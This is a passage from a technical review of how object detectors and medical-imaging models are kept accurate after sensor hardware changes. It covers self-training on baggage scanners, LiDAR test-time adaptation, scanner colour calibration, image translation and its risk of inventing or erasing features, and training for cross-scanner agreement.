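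Suppose the target images contain 100 knives and the teacher gives 40 of them a score above 0.8. With hard labels, the student trains on 40 knives labelled as knives and 60 labelled as background. The student may become less sensitive to knives, and so may the teacher, because its weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher would then label fewer knives in the next round.

Averaging protects against random errors, which differ from one version of the student to the next, but does little against an error that every version makes. Hardware shifts are likely to cause such errors, because a scanner changes the appearance of a given material in the same way each time. If thick glass on the new machine looks like dense metal did on the old one, the teacher will consistently mislabel thick glass bottles, and nothing in the target images will correct the student.

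The labelled source images limit the damage, which may be why the score in the table fell by 5 points without them. Sometimes they are unavailable, for example because a hospital can't share them. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* that a detector adapted without source data stays biased towards the source domain and accumulates errors. Training on both domains allows a detector to learn features that work in both. If it has only target images, it can learn only from its own source-trained predictions.

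To fix this, the team adds features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that was not trained on the source data. Giving these features too much weight at once disrupts the detector's predictions, and self-training would then amplify the disruption. The team therefore increases the weight in a trial on some target images, compares the predictions with the original detector's most confident ones, and picks the weight at which agreement starts to fall sharply.

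### Self-training on three baggage scanners

Heidari and colleagues applied ALDI++ to the three-machine EDS benchmark in December 2025. They tried three options for the backbone, the part of the network that computes the features. The first was VGG-16, an old convolutional network they used for a fair comparison with earlier methods such as PSN, the alignment network by Tao and colleagues. The second was FPN, which combines features at several scales, and the third was ViTDet, a transformer.

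| Training machine → test machine | PSN | ALDI++, VGG-16 | ALDI++, FPN | ALDI++, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| 1 → 3 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| 2 → 1 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| 2 → 3 | 57.8 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 79.4 |
| 3 → 1 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| 3 → 2 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| Average | 54.8 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 72.5 |

With VGG-16, ALDI++ leads PSN by only 1.6 points on average, and it does worse on both transfers to machine 2. Replacing VGG-16 with ViTDet adds 16 points. Heidari and colleagues give no score for a ViTDet detector trained only on source images, so this gain doesn't show that ViTDet adapts better. The 72.5 could mostly reflect a stronger detector that would have done well on the new machine without adaptation.

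Results from unadapted detectors suggest that the backbone's share is large. Cani and colleagues tested YOLOv8 with a Next-ViT backbone, which averaged 58.8 on EDS, more than ALDI++ with VGG-16. Their best unadapted detector, Co-DETR, reached 65.3. But a transformer backbone doesn't guarantee a better result, since the same Next-ViT lowered the average of another detector, RT-DETR, from 57.3 to 50.4.

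ALDI++ runs with feature alignment switched off, so the gain is not evidence for alignment either. Heidari and colleagues describe alignment as part of the framework, but it is off in ALDI++ because Kay and colleagues found that it made training less stable and hardly improved accuracy.

The scores for individual objects are hard to use because their average for ALDI++ doesn't match its average over the six transfers. By the object scores, ALDI++ with VGG-16 leads PSN by 7 points. It scores higher than PSN on knives (41.4 against 18.2) but lower on umbrellas (77.1 against 86.8), where it falls below even the unadapted detector. An improvement that large on knives would matter a great deal at a checkpoint, but someone should first reconcile the two tables.

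As with PSN, the choice of training machine still mattered after adaptation. It made a difference of 10 points for ViTDet on machine 2 and 8 points on machine 1.

### Weak baselines

According to Kay and colleagues, reported gains from adaptation are often too large. Researchers usually compare an adapted detector with one trained only on source data, but often only the adapted detector is trained with strong image alterations and weight averaging, although neither technique needs target data. Giving both to the source-only detector raised its mAP on the foggy streets by 7.2 points, and earlier papers had credited such gains to adaptation.

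The team then rebuilt five published methods with identical settings. In a test that moved from video game images to real streets, ALDI++ beat a properly trained source-only detector, but none of the five rebuilt methods did. On the foggy streets, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of a detector trained on target labels. A source-only detector with a newer backbone beat every adapted detector with an older one, and the benefit of adaptation shrank as the backbone improved.

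This casts doubt on the 16-point gain of ALDI++ with VGG-16 over Heidari's own baseline of 40.2. That baseline is a plain Faster R-CNN, so part of the gain may come from the burn-in phase, which uses no images from the new machine. Testing the detector after burn-in and before self-training would show how much each phase contributes.

According to Kay and colleagues, every published study of adaptive detectors, including their own work on ALDI++, has used labelled target images to choose settings and decide when to stop training. An airport without labels could not do this, so they regard the published results as an upper limit on what adaptation can achieve in practice.

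### Adaptation during use

The methods so far retrain the detector on target data before deployment. Test-time adaptation updates the detector during use, changing its weights slightly as it processes each new batch of data. It needs no labels or stored source data. This could suit a newly replaced sensor or one that wears slowly.

*FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) does this for LiDAR. The method links each laser point inside a predicted box to its nearest neighbours. A graph Fourier transform then splits the shape into components, from smooth ones that describe the overall form to rapidly varying ones that describe fine detail. In each of 12 frequency bands, the method measures how much the energy varies relative to its average (σ/μ). Bands that vary little within one dataset also tended to differ little between datasets, so the method treats them as less dependent on the sensor and surroundings.

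The method then uses two copies of the detector, similar to a teacher and a student. The first receives mainly points that the stable components describe well, and its predictions become pseudo-labels. The second receives the full shape with a random amount of the unstable components added or subtracted, and is trained to produce the same boxes. The filters that separate the components start from statistics of the source data and change as scans arrive.

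The next table shows average precision for three-dimensional boxes in transfers between public driving datasets:

| Transfer | Object | Unadapted | FIND | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → KITTI | Cars | 13.8 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
| Waymo → KITTI | Cars | 26.7 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | Cars | 17.2 | 19.7 | 34.9 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | Pedestrians | 0.8 | 2.0 | 18.9 |

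FIND closes 86 percent of the gap for cars when a detector moves from Waymo to KITTI, but only 14 percent from Waymo to nuScenes, whose sensor returns far fewer points from each object. A detector that finds almost no pedestrians before retraining can't produce useful labels for them.

The large gains in the first two rows may come partly from correcting an unusually simple error. In the move from nuScenes to KITTI, the unadapted detector scored 45.5 when only the box's outline from above had to match, but 13.8 when the full box had to match. So it found many cars but got their height or vertical position wrong. These datasets also come from different countries, so the results don't isolate the effect of the sensor.

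Li and colleagues try to isolate the effect of hardware in what they call controlled sensor-only experiments, which alter the same KITTI scenes. But the alterations include fog and rain as well as lost beams and interference between sensors. In the measurement model, z is constant while both e and h change, so the experiments can't show which frequency bands respond to hardware alone.

The accuracy scores are more useful because the paper lists them separately for each alteration. At the highest severity, FIND raised average precision for cars from 53.9 to 58.0 when beams were missing, from 41.2 to 46.2 when a change of sensor was simulated, and from 27.5 to 38.5 when echoes were incomplete. The average gain for fog, rain and snow was about 4 points. FIND seems to help with sensor faults at least as much as with weather, though most of the gains are modest.

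Speed is another limit. FIND took 194 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, while a LiDAR that turns ten times a second delivers a scan every 100 milliseconds. MOS, the strongest earlier method, took about 3 seconds. A vehicle could update the detector on only some of the scans, but Li and colleagues updated it on every batch. They also tested FIND on a continuous sequence of fog, rain and snow, where it scored only 0.4 points lower than when it adapted to each condition separately. This result is encouraging, but a test with three abrupt changes is little evidence of how FIND would handle years of slow wear.

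### Labels from a second vehicle

Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, tested how much labelled data can help. Their company, TIER IV, recorded data in Japan with two types of self-driving vehicle. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof and several 16-beam units around it. On the taller bus, this arrangement would leave blind spots along the lower sides and rear, so the bus has 40-beam units at the front, rear and front corners, plus 64-beam short-range units. The taxi data contain about 21,000 frames and the bus data about 13,000. Both use the same five classes and labelling rules.

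Tanaka and colleagues first trained one detector on both datasets, then made a copy for each vehicle and fine-tuned each copy by continuing its training on that vehicle's data alone.

| Training | mAP on the taxi | mAP on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle only | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Both vehicles | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Both vehicles, then fine-tuning on the vehicle in use | 64.7 | 65.6 |

Data from the other vehicle helped more than fine-tuning did, but combining datasets does not always help. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on four public driving datasets together lowered the score on every one of them, including a drop from 40.2 to 6.4 on Waymo. Those datasets came from different countries and used different labelling rules. Old data seem worth keeping after a hardware change, as long as the labels mean the same thing.

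Some classes scored lower even though the average improved. On the taxi, the detector fine-tuned after joint training scored 65.0 for pedestrians, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on taxi data alone. Most of the improvement was in buses and bicycles. An operator who cares most about pedestrians might prefer the detector trained only on taxi data.

The detector has four parts. An encoder summarises the laser points in each small area, the backbone computes spatial features, the neck combines them across scales, and the head outputs boxes and classes. The team fine-tuned different combinations of parts while freezing the rest:

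| Parts fine-tuned | mAP on the taxi | mAP on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Head | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Backbone | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Encoder and backbone | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Backbone and neck | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| All four | 64.1 | 65.1 |

Adjusting only the head did not help, which suggests that a different sensor layout affects the features more than the final decision. Adjusting the backbone and neck together worked best, but the lead over the other good combinations is small enough to be due to chance.

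The team also measured how much the weights changed, as the sum of absolute changes divided by the sum of absolute weights. The neck differed most between the detector trained only on the taxi and the one trained only on the bus. Compared with the jointly trained detector, the encoder had changed most and the head least. The backbone changed most in absolute terms because it holds 83 percent of the weights. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the encoder's large relative change to its small size, only 1,360 weights. But dividing by the sum of absolute weights should already correct for that, so the encoder may be more sensitive to the sensor layout than they assume. The fine-tuning scores are better evidence than any of these measurements, because networks trained separately can reach different weights by chance.

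### What the labels cost

The same study shows how many labels an operator needs. A detector trained only on the taxi scored 53.1 on the bus. The team then fine-tuned it with growing shares of the labelled bus data:

| Bus labels used | mAP on the bus |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 62.9 |
| 50% | 63.4 |
| 100% | 64.6 |

Retraining the taxi detector on the first tenth of the bus labels raised its score by 8.7 points, and adding the remaining labels raised it by another 2.8. With only the first tenth, it came within 0.2 points of a detector trained solely on the full bus data. For an operator who already has a detector for one vehicle, this cuts the labelling work for the next by about 90 percent with almost no loss in performance.

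Even a tenth can mean labelling as many as 1,300 frames. If these are as crowded as the European street scenes that Richter and colleagues labelled, with 33 boxes per frame, annotators would have to draw about 43,000 boxes.

Unlabelled bus data did not replace this work. The team used a larger, slower detector to pseudo-label the bus data, then fine-tuned the taxi detector on those labels, and the score fell from 53.1 to 52.0. The score for detecting buses rose by 4 points, but the score for pedestrians fell from 65.0 to 58.6, probably because the pseudo-labels were poor for small objects. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that self-training works better between public datasets because the detector initially misses many objects that it can learn to find. Between two sensor layouts, it already finds most objects, and improving it requires labels more precise than its own predictions. However,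 their pseudo-labels came from a fixed detector, and labels from one that improves during training might have worked better.

### When the new data contain few threats

Both kinds of retraining are harder when the objects of interest are rare, as they are in ordinary luggage. EDS images contain 2.2 labelled objects on average, but Cani and colleagues report that only 0.8 percent of the subway-station images in SIXray (8,929 of 1,059,231) were originally labelled as containing a prohibited item.

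At that rate, 10,000 bags from a new scanner include 84 with a prohibited item. Suppose the teacher finds half of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other bags. Then 42 of its threat labels are correct and 99 are false, so 70 percent of the objects it labels as threats are harmless. With a stricter threshold, it might find 17 threats and wrongly flag only 10 bags, but the student would then train on the other 67 threats as background. No threshold avoids both problems unless the teacher already works well on the new machine.

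Missing boxes seem to do more harm than false ones. When Li and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the predicted boxes that guide FIND's adaptation from nuScenes to KITTI, average precision fell by 2.6 points. Adding 10 percent false boxes lowered it by only 0.4 points. In a harder test, FIND with missing boxes scored slightly below MOS. Cars are common in these scans, so precision would probably fall more for a rare object.

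Source images supply correctly labelled threats, but these all come from the old machine, so the detector can learn to treat the new machine's noise texture as a sign that a bag is safe. Sigman and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut with their checkpoint scans.

Treating unflagged bags as harmless also introduces errors. Later researchers searched the roughly one million SIXray images with no labelled prohibited item and, after manual checks, found 2,578 that contained one. So at least 22 percent of the images with prohibited items originally had no label for them.

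Labelling bags at random is inefficient because only about eight in 1,000 would contain a prohibited item. An airport can get more examples by packing known prohibited items into test bags and scanning them on the new machine. It can then mix these images with the machine's scans of ordinary bags, so that both threats and harmless bags appear with the new machine's texture. It also needs separate packed bags for testing. If a retrained detector finds six of eight threats, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35 to 97 percent, which is too wide to tell whether retraining helped.

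## Can the signal be corrected and the detector left alone?

A laboratory with five scanners and four detectors might need 20 thresholds or 20 retrained detectors. If it could convert every scanner's output to one standard, it would need only five corrections. Staff could also inspect a corrected image more easily than the weights of a retrained network. Methods range from measuring a known object on each machine to training a network on two sets of unrelated images, and the risks are greater when less is known about the instrument.

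### Measuring a known object

In the earlier example of two baggage scanners with different beams, 4 cm of one material let through 13.5 percent of the beam on the first machine and 16.5 percent on the second. An engineer who scanned blocks of this material in several thicknesses would find that the logarithm of the transmission on the second machine is always 0.9 times that on the first. Raising each reading to the power 1/0.9 removes the difference:

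0.165^(1/0.9) = 0.135

This exponent is right only for that material. A correction for practical use needs blocks of several materials, and usually both energy readings to identify the material in the bag.

For slide scanners, the known object is a glass slide with coloured patches. An early one, which *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes, had nine patches of plastic and dyed polyester. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, tested a commercial slide called Sierra, whose patches contain common tissue stains at different strengths. The procedure has four steps:

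1. A spectrophotometer, which measures how much light of each wavelength gets through, determines the true colour of every patch.
2. The laboratory scans the slide with the settings it uses for tissue.
3. Software compares the recorded colours with the true ones and interpolates between them. The result is a colour profile of the scanner.
4. The profile converts every pixel of later scans to a standard colour space.

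The patches should absorb light much as stained tissue does, because two materials with different spectra can produce the same colour values on one scanner and different values on another. A profile based on ordinary printed colours could therefore be wrong for tissue.

The team trained a network on 3,651 biopsies from one Aperio scanner to find and grade prostate cancer. They tested it on 1,161 biopsies from three hospitals, each with a different model of Hamamatsu scanner. For all three, they used the same threshold, chosen on separate slides from Karolinska. The last two columns of the table show corrections that estimate the colours from the tissue images instead of a reference slide. Kappa here measures agreement with the pathologists' grades.

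| Hospital | Measure | No correction | Sierra slide | Macenko | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | Sensitivity | 98.7% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| | False alarms | 18.7% | 1.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| | Kappa for grading | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Aarhus | Sensitivity | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| | False alarms | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| | Kappa for grading | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
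| Stavanger | Sensitivity | 51.8% | 90.4% | 37.8% | 96.8% |
| | False alarms | 0.3% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 11.8% |
| | Kappa for grading | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

At Stavanger, the uncorrected detector missed 121 of 251 biopsies with cancer, and the corrected one missed 24. The AUC was about 0.98 with and without correction, so the uncorrected detector ranked the biopsies well. A new threshold could probably have recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but choosing it would have required local diagnoses, while the calibration slide requires none.

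For each column, the team retrained the detector on training images that had gone through the same correction. The results therefore support a common standard for both training and use, but they do not show that correction can repair an existing detector. A laboratory could try to keep its old detector by combining two profiles, one from the new scanner to the standard and one from the standard to the training scanner, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

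The benefit was smaller for a second system built on UNI, an encoder trained on many kinds of tissue. Its kappa rose by 0.02 at Karolinska, 0.04 at Aarhus and 0.12 at Stavanger, but only the Stavanger gain was statistically significant. The correction also depends on how well the profile was measured. When the team used the profile that the Aperio's manufacturer embeds in its images, the detector did worse than with no correction.

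A colour profile treats each pixel separately, so it can't correct blur or noise. It also doesn't remove differences in staining, which happen before the scan. In *Standardizing HER2 immunohistochemistry assessment*, Ohnishi, Ohnishi and colleagues (2023) use two calibrator slides to address colour differences from both scanning and staining. The laboratory stains one of the slides, which carries microbeads coated with known amounts of peptide, so its colours show how strong the staining was.

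Both the reference slide and the scanner wear over time. Each Sierra slide lasts for 100 uses or 12 months. In a preprint of the same study, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) report using a new slide at Stavanger to avoid the effects of ageing. For two of the scanners, more than a year passed between scanning the biopsies and scanning the reference, and profiles made closer to the biopsy scans might have worked better. One author works for PathQA, which makes the slide and computed the profiles, so an independent test would be valuable.

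### Estimating hidden wear from unlabelled data

Sometimes no reference object is available, but an engineer knows what kind of fault to expect. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. It needs data from before and after the change, but no labels or matching pairs of measurements.

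The method uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the values in one dataset would have to move to match the other. For the two cameras that record the same grey card as 100 and 102, this distance is 2. A correction that removes half the error reduces it to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence here stays at its maximum until the values match exactly, so it can't show whether a correction is reducing the error.

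The distance can be written as

W = max over C of [average C(reference data) − average C(corrected data)]

where C is any function whose output changes by no more than its input does. A neural network called the critic approximates the best C. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write the suspected fault as a formula with unknown parameters, and start with values that change nothing.
2. Apply the current correction to a batch of the new data.
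3. Train the critic to give the reference data higher scores than the corrected data, and limit the size of its weights so that its output can't change too steeply.
4. After several critic updates, adjust the parameters so that the corrected data receive higher scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the parameters settle.

This method is related to adversarial alignment, which lets the feature extractor change the features in almost any way. Here, training can alter only the parameters of a physical formula, so a correction that multiplies the signal by a constant can't make a knife appear in the scan of an empty bag.

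The first test used a simulated particle tracker with three planes, each of which records where a particle passes through. The team moved the middle plane by 0.01 units, and the method had to find the offset that would undo the move. The error stayed below 0.001 at low and moderate noise but rose quickly once the noise was about as large as the shift.

The other test used a simulated calorimeter, an instrument that measures a particle's energy with many small cells. The team simulated 100,000 particles and multiplied each cell's signal by an ageing coefficient between 0 and 1. Cells that received more hits aged more, and each coefficient also had a random deviation of about 0.01. The method estimated the coefficients with a typical error of 0.0176, so if a cell had kept 80 percent of its signal, the estimate would usually lie between about 78 and 82 percent.

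A simpler estimate, the ratio of each cell's average signal after ageing to its average before, had an error of 0.0562. The adversarial method explained 90 percent of the variation between cells, which implies that the true coefficients had a standard deviation of about 0.055. The simpler estimate is therefore a weak benchmark, because it was no better than giving every cell the average coefficient.

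The method also seems to recover the general pattern of wear much better than the condition of a single cell. With random deviations of 0.05, its error was about 0.047, slightly less than the error of about 0.052 it would have had if it had found the general pattern but missed every individual deviation.

In both simulations, the fault had exactly the form that the correction assumed, and the same kinds of particle arrived before and after the change. In a real experiment, a drop in the particles' average energy could be mistaken for ageing in all the cells. Ali and colleagues present the method as an addition to established calibration with tools such as lasers and radioactive sources.

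### Matching colours and removing them

Histogram matching assumes even less about the instrument. It applies percentile matching to pixel values instead of scores, with the training images as the reference:

x′ = F_source⁻¹(F_target(x))

where F(x) is the share of pixels with a value of x or less. Suppose cell nuclei make up the darkest 20 percent of pixels in the training images, with values below 100. If a new scanner records everything 10 levels lighter, its darkest 20 percent lie below 110, and histogram matching correctly maps 110 to 100. But if the scanner is the same and the new slides simply contain fewer nuclei, the darkest 20 percent may also lie below 110. The calculation is then identical, and it darkens ordinary tissue until some of it looks like nuclei.

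The Macenko method is more specific to pathology. It estimates the colours of the two main dyes on each slide and rescales them to match the training slides. It helped at Karolinska, but at Stavanger it lowered the AUC from about 0.98 to 0.79. The mix of cases may partly explain the drop, since 71 percent of the Stavanger biopsies were benign, compared with 20 percent in the training data. A slide with few nuclei contains less of the purple dye, and the method could treat this as weak staining. This explanation is unproven, because CycleGAN worked well on the same biopsies.

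Removing information about the site doesn't necessarily improve a detector either. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) applied ComBat to brain scans. This statistical method adjusts the averages and spreads of features from different sites. It made the site harder to identify with a classifier, but diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

If colour differs between scanners, another option is to discard it by converting the images to grayscale. Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) compared six ways to do this in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*. The simplest averages the red, green and blue values. A common alternative weights them by the eye's sensitivity, as 0.30R + 0.59G + 0.11B. The team's own method, ACSRM, calculates the weights for each image from the relations between its colour channels.

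Their scanner test used images of the same breast cancer tissue from an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner. Networks trained on the Aperio images graded how abnormal the cell nuclei looked. The table shows F1 scores for the best colour network and the best greyscale one, which the team trained on grey images from the start.

| Grade | Colour, Aperio | Colour, Hamamatsu | Greyscale, Aperio | Greyscale, Hamamatsu |
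|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Greyscale did not help with moderate cases, where both networks fell from 0.71 to 0.39. It helped only with severe cases, and the test set contained just 22 of these. The greyscale network did better on them with the unfamiliar scanner than with its own, which suggests that chance played a part.

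Removing colour was not enough by itself either. The best greyscale result came from a transformer called Swin-B with ACSRM, which averaged 0.39 over the three grades on the Hamamatsu images. The same network averaged 0.17 with colour and 0.19 with the common weighted greyscale. In a separate test between two hospitals, all six conversions raised Swin-B's F1 score from 0.50 to between 0.75 and 0.78, but the hospitals differed in staining and patients as well as scanners.

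A drawback of greyscale conversion is that different colours can become the same shade of grey. Srisermphoak and colleagues observed this in deep purple regions of tissue, where the grey images lost local contrast and the colour network did better.

### Translating images between cameras

A neural network can learn a more complex correction. CycleGAN, a well-known method, uses unpaired images from two cameras to train two translators, one for each direction. Two other networks try to distinguish translated images from real ones. An image passed through both translators must also come back roughly unchanged.

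Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted this to photographs of the retina in *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. Their detector grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The translator calculates a correction and adds it to the photograph, and the training penalties help keep this correction small. The detector stays unchanged. The next table shows kappa for a detector that was trained on camera brand A and scored 0.877 on that brand.

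| Camera brand | No correction | Residual translation | Ordinary CycleGAN | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.782 | 0.764 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.781 | 0.754 | 0.695 |
| E | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.729 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.764 | 0.761 |

Residual translation helped on three of four brands and closed about a fifth of the average gap to brand A. Ordinary CycleGAN made the detector worse on two brands.

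It is unclear how much of the gap the cameras caused. In the team's second dataset, from hospitals in China, 32 percent of the training images from one brand showed disease that needed referral, compared with 38 to 65 percent for the other four brands. Training a translator to make one brand's images look like another's would therefore expose it to differences in disease rates as well as in cameras.

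Later work has removed some of these weaknesses. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, photographed the same eyes with a portable Optain camera and a desktop Topcon camera. Their translator learned a standard style from about 20,000 desktop photographs and needed no training images from the new camera.

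| Training images | Test images | Accuracy, portable camera | Accuracy, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Original and translated | Translated | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Translation alone made the detector worse on the portable camera, even though the team had retrained it on translated images. The detector improved only when trained on both kinds of image, and its confidence interval overlaps with the original detector's. The larger variety of training images might explain the gain. To find out, the team would have to test this detector on the original photographs too. The authors' affiliations include Optain Health, which makes the portable camera.

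*Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* reports a more favourable result. After CycleGAN standardised the images, a detector's AUC was only 0.013 lower on two devices that supplied no training data. The drop might have been just as small without CycleGAN, and according to the paper, differences between populations may remain.

Translating one machine's signal to match another's cannot fix some losses. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained models on retinal photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on photographs from a Nikon. The AUC for diabetic retinopathy hardly changed, from 0.940 to 0.946, but the AUC for retinal bleeding fell from 0.804 to 0.569. A team that checked only diabetic retinopathy would have missed this drop.

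Specialists judged the visible area of the retina inadequate in 15.8 percent of the Nikon images and 4.8 percent of the Canon images. If bleeding lies outside the picture, a correction can't recover it, and anything a translator fills in there isn't based on a measurement. Tang notes that the data can't separate the effect of image quality from other effects of the camera. The patients also differed, and the confidence intervals for bleeding are wide.

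### How a translator can add or remove a tumour

Training on unpaired images rewards a translator for output that looks like the target dataset as a whole. If that dataset contains few tumours, removing tumours improves the match. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with simulated brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained models to turn one type of MRI image into another, and varied the share of target images with a tumour from 0 to 100 percent in 11 steps. For CycleGAN, the share of source images with a tumour stayed at half.

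The share of CycleGAN's output that a separate classifier labelled as having a tumour rose with the share of target images that had tumours. When no target images had tumours, CycleGAN erased tumours from images of sick brains, and when all of them did, it added tumours to images of healthy brains. The classifier was right only 80 percent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the changes are visible in the images.

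The round-trip requirement doesn't prevent a translator from removing a tumour, because the translated image can still contain enough hidden information to restore it on the way back. Training on exact pairs and penalising each wrong pixel was the most reliable of the methods tested, but a model trained this way on images without tumours still failed to translate tumours correctly.

The experiment changed the type of image rather than the machine, but translating between machines carries the same risk. In the baggage data that Sigman and colleagues used, every packed bag contained a threat and almost none of the checkpoint bags did. A translator that made checkpoint scans resemble the packed bags could improve the match by adding threats to images of harmless bags. Translating in the other direction could erase knives from the training images but leave their labels, which would teach a detector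 to report knives where none are visible.

Invented objects are also a problem when the environment changes. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) found that when a network turns daytime images into night-time ones, the objects it invents significantly impair later tasks. The paper's method, which includes a network that detects such objects during training, improved object detection on several datasets.

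In Ji and colleagues' results, CycleGAN raised the false alarm rate at Stavanger from 0.3 to 11.8 percent, which is a possible warning sign. The translation probably raised the scores in general and did not draw convincing tumours into many healthy biopsies, because the AUC stayed at about 0.98.

### Telling the instrument from the population

Suppose a scanner records x = g · s, where g is its gain and s is the signal that comes through the bag. At a new site, every percentile of x is 20 percent lower. The gain may have dropped by 20 percent, or the bags may let through 20 percent less radiation. Both changes would produce the same readings, so no method can distinguish them using x alone, however many bags it analyses.

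Recording the same objects on both machines solves this problem because s is then the same. The objects have to cover the materials that matter. Recordings of plastic blocks, for example, are little help in predicting how steel will look on the new machine.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses repeated scans of the same tissue to correct an encoder's features instead of the image. The method learns how features shift between scanners, then estimates the shift for one region of a slide from nine others on the same slide. It brought features from different scanners 16 to 39 percent closer together. More than 90 percent of this improvement remained when the nine regions came from an unrelated slide scanned on the same machine, so most of the correction seems to depend on the scanner rather than the tissue. Hou and Huang warn that the feature directions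 they correct may contain biological information, and they did not test whether diagnosis improved.

If it isn't possible to record the same objects on both machines, random assignment is the next best choice. An airport could send bags from one queue to the old and new scanners at random for a few days. The contents would then differ only by chance, so an engineer using histogram matching or the Wasserstein method could attribute a consistent difference to the machines. If the airport instead compared last year's bags on the old scanner with this year's on the new one, the difference could also come from a change in the contents.

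The form of the correction can also help identify a change in the hardware. In the tracker, particles travel in straight lines, so a particle's positions on the outer planes determine where it should cross the middle one. A constant deviation from the expected position means a plane has moved, wherever the particles come from. There is no comparable check for an equal loss of gain in every cell of a calorimeter.

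An engineer can test a correction method by applying it to two sets of data from the same unchanged machine, such as bags from a business route and bags from a holiday route. The method should make no correction, and if it makes one, it is responding to differences in the luggage. A second test is to scan the same knife on both machines and compare the knife's pixels after correction, because the average match over a whole bag can improve while the knife becomes harder to see.

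## What can be done before the new machine has produced data?

The remedies described so far need at least some recordings from the new machine. A company that sells one detector to many airports can't collect these in advance for every scanner, and some of the scanners may not exist yet. Training for target domains from which no data are available is called domain generalisation. The solar-panel detector GDDS is an example, since its developers trained it without images from the new production lines. Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, contrasts domain generalisation with domain adaptation, which bridges the gap between domains when data from both are available.

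Developers can record the same objects on several machines and train the detector to produce consistent results across them. They can also simulate the machines they lack, or train on many devices and test on one left out of training.

### Training for agreement

Ryu and colleagues built SCORPION, their set of 2,400 matching images from five slide scanners, to measure agreement directly. A model marks the cancer, the supporting tissue and the background in each image, and the Dice score compares the marked areas from two scanners:

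Dice = 2 × shared area / (area on scanner 1 + area on scanner 2)

Identical areas score 100 percent. Five scanners form ten pairs, and the team reports the lowest score as well as the average.

Their training method, SimCons, adds a penalty for disagreement to the usual loss:

L = L_task(F(x), y) + λ · L_consistency(F(x), F(S(x)))

F is the model, x is a training image with label y, and S(x) is a copy of x with altered colours or contrast. The training images came from only two of the five scanners, so SimCons trains with these altered copies in place of real paired scans. The real pairs are kept for testing, which includes the three scanners not used in training.

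| Training | Average agreement | Agreement of worst pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Random colour changes and SimCons | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Broad colour patterns from other images | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| The same patterns and SimCons | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

In the best version, altering the colours accounts for 3.2 of the 5.4 points gained in average agreement, and the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. But the accuracy figures come from images from the two training scanners, so they aren't evidence that the model became more accurate on the other three.

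In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) trained on real pairs, meaning scans of the same specimen from different scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and tested five foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained on many slides. They trained a small network on top of each encoder to predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. With all five encoders, the network's score for a specimen depended on the scanner.

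Their remedy, ScanGen, leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small network h that converts its features. For specimens m and n and scanners 1 and 2, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · d(h(m₁), h(m₂))² + α · max(0, r − d(h(m₁), h(n₁)))²

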